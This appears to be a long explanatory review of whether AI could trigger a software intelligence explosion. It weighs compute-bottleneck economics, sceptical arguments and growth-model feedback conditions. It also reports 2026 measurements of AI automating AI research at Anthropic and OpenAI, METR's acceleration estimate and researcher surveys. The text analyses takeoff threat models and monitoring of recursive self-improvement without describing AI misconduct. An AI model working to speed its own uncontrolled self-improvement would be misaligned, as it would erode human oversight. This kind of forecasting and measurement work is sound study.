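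In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimated these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of about six would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, starting today, could not make software progress seven times faster, even though they could choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He bases this point on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

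He also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability, so labour and experiments both grow. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient software does not allow more of these, because the biggest runs use it too. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the biggest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

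Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would start to limit progress only late in an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI laboratories themselves. They gathered data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments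 near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they rely on prices that moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

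The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A different ratio would matter only if it had varied, but nobody has shown that it stayed the same.

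The disagreement matters a great deal in their model. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, which is also Ord's condition. This means that the growing workforce must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

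Compute could prevent an explosion even if the elasticity were exactly 1 and there were no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories. At an elasticity of 1, extra labour then acts only on the remaining third, so the paper divides the returns to research by three. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of these returns for three fields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, which the correction reduces to between 0.4 and about 0.6. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation without the correction, but would gradually slow down with it.

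The correction assumes that better software does not increase the number of useful experiments. If small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, efficiency gains increase that number along with the number of researchers, and the reason for dividing by three no longer holds. The evidence is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithmic progress had made pretraining about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small scales. Perhaps many improvements help only with more chips, in which case automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress. Or perhaps developers looked for improvements of this kind because they knew more chips were coming, and would have found others if they had needed to.

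Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest tests. For now, the compute bottleneck is the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion, because it would apply even if AI could do everything a human researcher does. It is weaker against a takeoff that also involves building more chips.

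### Whether a system can raise its own intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He denied that a system can keep increasing its intelligence by itself.

Chollet's first premise is that general intelligence does not exist. According to his summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it in a hostile summary of the essay, that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. However, the world is not random. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion of Chollet's essay, makes the obvious reply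 that a superintelligence would only have to outperform humans in this universe, and that its helplessness in a completely random one would not matter.

Chollet's next premise is that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can achieve. His evidence is that people of extraordinary intelligence do not usually achieve equally extraordinary things. Aaronson offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Three examples are too few to establish what usually happens, but the comparison between AI and humans is weak anyway. Even the cleverest person has one body and one working life, whereas a company could run a million copies of an AI that does research and give each the tools its best employees have.

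Chollet also argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation rather than in individual brains. This is plausible, but AI developers already train their systems on much of what civilisation has written down, and the growth models describe a large community of AI researchers rather than a single genius. His last argument, in Aaronson's summary, is that recursive self-improvement is impossible because humans do not recursively improve themselves. But software developers copy and rewrite programs every day, which humans cannot do with their own brains.

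Chollet has a good case against the idea that an isolated machine could think its way to superintelligence, because an AI that improves AI needs experiments, data and chips from outside itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to work out how much of these inputs it needs, a question that Chollet's premises do not settle.

Thorstad's argument is harder to answer because he grants more. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he rejects the claim that AI's intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond the average human's.

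Bottlenecks are one of his five reasons. Another is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand on anyone who predicts growth of that size, but less fair for a forecast of five years of progress in one year. He also argues that ideas become harder to find, which the growth models already include. The disagreement is over whether the AI workforce would grow quickly enough to compensate.

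His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits are serious for any takeoff that depends on better hardware, but a software intelligence explosion would use existing chips.

The fifth reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess and Go results depend partly on the choice of scale, since the ratings are logarithmic. But Thorstad's point, like Ord's distinction between labour and intelligence, counts against treating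 a gain in efficiency as an equal gain in intelligence.

Thorstad then examines the arguments in favour. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped produce the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design anything similar. Bostrom expected rapid improvements after the first brain emulation, though he conceded that diminishing returns might soon set in. Thorstad replies that a few quick improvements to a new technology are normal and do not add up to superintelligence.

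Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom holds up well, because neither gave strong reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue through many rounds of self-improvement. But Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A takeoff that packed several years of progress into one and then levelled off could fit that description. His paper came out before Eth and Davidson collected estimates of returns in AI research itself. Those estimates are the kind of evidence he asked for, but they are too uncertain to show that growth would accelerate.

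### A world that adapts slowly

Even if AI improved very quickly, hospitals, factories and governments might take decades to make full use of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products based on them, such as AI code editors, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because of regulation and because organisations change slowly. In slides for a talk about the paper, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

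Business surveys offer some support for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. A slow start is compatible with almost any later course, so the survey of executives is weak evidence about what much more capable AI would do.

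More importantly for takeoff, the feedback loop runs mostly inside a few AI companies. A hospital may need regulatory approval, new procedures and retrained staff before it can rely on an AI system. An AI company can use a new system in its own research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues note, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Slow diffusion is therefore mainly an argument against the claim that a century of technological progress could soon happen in a decade. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that AI will automate AI research or speed up its own development.

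Slow adoption could still limit AI research by reducing revenue from customers, which helps pay for chips. This effect is weak at present because investors who expect large future revenues fund most of the laboratories' spending, but they might stop if those revenues were slow to arrive. Political opposition could have a similar effect. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. Lower funding or political opposition would slow the supply of new chips, but companies would keep the chips they already own.

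The outside world can also limit what AI learns. An AI can repeatedly change a piece of AI code, run it and see whether it works better, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from real experiments. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything at once.

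### Cunningham and colleagues' calculation

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, combined these influences into a single test. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if human researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

research returns × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of software efficiency > 1

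In each round of the loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra effort improves the software again. The product measures the combined effect of these steps. If it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

The economists set research returns at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, and the economists assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research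 productivity would have to be 15 percent higher with the newer model.

The actual productivity gain is the least certain part. In a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the benefit was close to zero in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and at that rate doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by only about half. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough. They also think the true figure is probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate their gains and their work is only one input to research.

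Small changes to the inputs could reverse this result. The economists also list a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. But in a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point.

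The 9 percent also averages over more than a year, during which the feedback seems to have grown stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

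The feedback could also weaken again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that can reach only the low-hanging apples. If recent gains came mostly from easy improvements, they may not continue at the same rate.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help, but AI companies do not publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the research effort AI already provides. As an easier substitute, the economists suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

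## Measurements of AI doing AI research

In 2026, outside researchers tested AI on real research questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on how much of their own research was done by AI. In November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

### Unpublished papers as a test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most independent test. Earlier tests mostly gave an AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps alone) a number to improve, such as the speed of a piece of code. Researchers also have to decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an idea has failed, which no automatic score measures. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference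 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

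The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about AI models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips for experiments and full web access.

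The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. Humans did none of the research, though they patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

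The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents responded poorly when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model could provide the signal the agent was looking for. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

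The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use reviews like these to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

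The team repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held the agents back. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. It again produced a paper with no new contribution.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30 percent chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was right, two papers would both be rejected about half the time. The low scores and recurring mistakes are stronger evidence than the number of rejections.

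The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are among the paper's authors, and the paper discloses that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The team published the reviews, and the logs where it could, so that others can check its interpretation. It could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

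Even if the result holds for newer models, it might matter little for takeoff. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving well-specified metrics.

### Tasks with a fixed score

AI does far better when the target is a number. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

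The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, as Anthropic notes. Engineers have usually already put a lot of work into the code for a real training run, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started with the same code.

A second experiment by Anthropic looks more like research. Its agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

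The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and did so poorly.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64 percent. Choosing moments when the researchers had erred made them easier to beat. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's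 suggestion was judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the results don't show that it is better than the researchers'.

Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the shadow evaluations tested a skill that laboratories need only occasionally. But that skill will delay automation longest if progress depends more on knowing which results to trust and when to abandon an idea.

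### METR's time horizon

Each of these tests covers one kind of task. METR uses time horizons to try to compare models of very different ability on one scale, the length of the tasks they can do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to do a set of software tasks and recorded how long they took. One task, making a financial testing tool run on graphics chips, took them about eight hours. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes.

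GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Anthropic cites horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It says the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, which would raise the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to about eightfold.

The faster trend is only weak evidence of a feedback loop. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward, but for much of that period AI did little of the work of AI research. Before February 2025, for example, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Something else must therefore have caused most of the early acceleration.

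METR's current tasks are also too short to measure Mythos Preview reliably. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and one more success or failure can move it by hours. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to calibrate, because timing a month-long task would require METR to pay several programmers for a month each.

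No one can therefore tell from METR's tasks whether the horizon started to grow faster or slower in 2026. The horizon also measures software work with clear goals, so a model with a horizon of many hours could still fail at the kind of question that Kirgis and colleagues set.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. Level 0 means no AI involvement, and level 5 means AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while a human supervises.

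Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month. According to Globaia, Claude led 1 percent of the work in March 2026, 12 percent in May and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5.

Claude made these ratings. Anthropic found that they matched its staff's ratings exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude does not seem to be a worse judge than the staff, but the levels are vague. Roughly two-thirds of the work was at level 3, one level short of counting as led by Claude, so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" would raise the index a lot. The steep rise since March is more convincing than the 26 percent itself, provided that Claude applied the same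 standard every month. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other laboratories could follow.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The term refers to AI that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and has not published a test that outsiders could repeat.

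The figures OpenAI did publish mostly concern how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a human worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show how much work researchers hand over, but a day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one.

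OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but falls far short of the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. High-level planning also made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

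OpenAI researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. More AI help may be one reason, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, and did not estimate how much faster its models were improving.

### Whether progress has sped up

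In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its AI for free for the work.

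The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch's index, which assumes nothing about how abilities change over time and so does not build in an acceleration. Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

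That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The 1.4 estimate could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since been catching up. It could also be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

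The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, was about 1.7. METR's is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

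METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of it doing so.

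If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. People still disagree about what the finding means for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already.

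Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining what caused the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

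Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts METR raised about its own estimate. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

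The assessment is still the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research at a leading company. It is not evidence of a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its models improved. A doubled pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself, which is the condition Cunningham and colleagues set, because a loop in which each round adds less than the last can also double the pace before the effect runs out.

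### Why automation can outrun progress

At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Employees who used its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

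Part of the gap comes from how an automation index counts tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal tasks, each of which takes a person half an hour when AI collaborates and a quarter of an hour when AI leads. If all 100 start at "collaborates" and 26 move up to "leads", the index rises from zero to 26 percent. The human time needed falls from 50 hours to 43.5, so the laboratory would work only about 15 percent faster, even if human time were the only thing holding research back.

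AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one kind of software error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to do it, so the company did not gain four years of its most valuable work. An employee who compares their output with and without AI may still count all four years as a gain.

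Employees' estimates are poor evidence. METR's figure of 12 came from informal polls on Slack, and METR gave them very little weight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, had already pointed to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

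The rest of the gap is what Amdahl's law predicts. People at Anthropic now have more code than they can easily review and more ideas than they can pursue. If AI also took over this remaining work, a small further rise in automation could speed up research much more than the first 26 percent did. A low speed-up at a high level of automation therefore doesn't prove that the speed-up will stay low.

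For these reasons, neither the amount of code AI writes nor the share of tasks it leads would reliably show that a takeoff had begun. The most direct sign would be a rate of improvement that kept rising, measured on the same scale and after accounting for growth in chips and staff. A single rise from 15 to 29 points a year is not enough. Globaia describes two readings of METR's result. AI may have given research a one-time boost, so that progress continues at about the present pace, or each gain may speed up the next, so that the pace keeps increasing.

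The two readings lead to different predictions for 2027. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would gain about 30 points that year. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that a feedback loop would instead bring four to five years of progress at the old pace, or 60 to 75 points. This difference should be visible even with METR's wide margins of error, as long as the tests remain hard enough to tell the best models apart.

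Detecting an acceleration in time would require access to unreleased models, because public ones can be months behind. Repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of AI would also help. If scores on the index rose sharply while agents kept abandoning good questions after a few hours, the acceleration would be limited to work that a computer can grade.

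## Surveys and forecasting panels on the speed of takeoff

Several groups have asked people to estimate how fast AI would improve once it did all the research itself, because measurements of today's AI can't show this. Since 2012, surveys have asked hundreds of AI researchers what they expect in the years after AI reaches human level. In 2025, a small panel estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed.

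The surveys measure takeoff from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI at human level. The exact definition varies between surveys and affects what the answers mean for takeoff.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The third group was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most cited authors in the field.

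Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30 years.

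The groups disagreed mainly about the longer period. The most cited authors gave medians of 5 percent for two years and 50 percent for 30 years, while people from the AGI conferences gave 15 and 90 percent. Neither group thought superintelligence was likely within two years. The AGI group were more likely to reply, and their 72 respondents made up 42 percent of the sample, compared with 17 percent for the most cited authors. The overall 30-year figure of 75 percent therefore depends heavily on who replied. People who attend conferences on human-level AI may have thought harder about what follows it, but they may also have gone because they already expected dramatic results.

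### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four larger surveys since 2016. The first went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The second, in 2022, went to a random half of the researchers who had published at either conference in 2021. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same in these three surveys.

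*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results alongside the earlier ones. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so only about one in nine of the 2,778 participants in 2023 answered the questions about takeoff.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
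| People who judged the intelligence-explosion argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Median chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Median chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median chance of AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

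The question about the intelligence explosion presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct.

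*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the spread of answers to the first survey:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2016 |
| --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The researchers were divided, with more at the sceptical end of the scale than at the other. Half of them chose "about even" or higher, which put the median at the bottom of the "about even" range. In 2023, 53 percent did. With only 299 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, too wide to show that such answers had become more common since 2016.

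### An argument is not a forecast

The question behind the 53 percent did not ask for the chance of an intelligence explosion, so the figure does not show that most AI researchers think one is at least as likely as not. Grace and colleagues come close to that claim in a chart caption, writing that a majority of respondents since 2016 have thought it likely, or about an even chance, that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI.

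The argument is only that the feedback loop could make progress ten times faster. A researcher could answer that it is "quite likely" to be correct and still put the chance of an explosion at 20 percent, because they think new laws, a war or a shortage of chips would probably prevent one. Another might reject the argument because five years seems too short, yet expect the same acceleration over 15 years.

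The starting points also differ. The argument starts when AI does nearly all research and development, while the period in the caption starts at HLMI, and these milestones might be years apart.

Grouping "about even" with the higher answers also makes the result sound more favourable. That answer covers probabilities from 41 to 60 percent, so it includes people who think the argument is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right. In 2016, 50 percent of respondents answered "about even" or higher, but only 29 percent chose one of the two ranges that clearly favour the argument.

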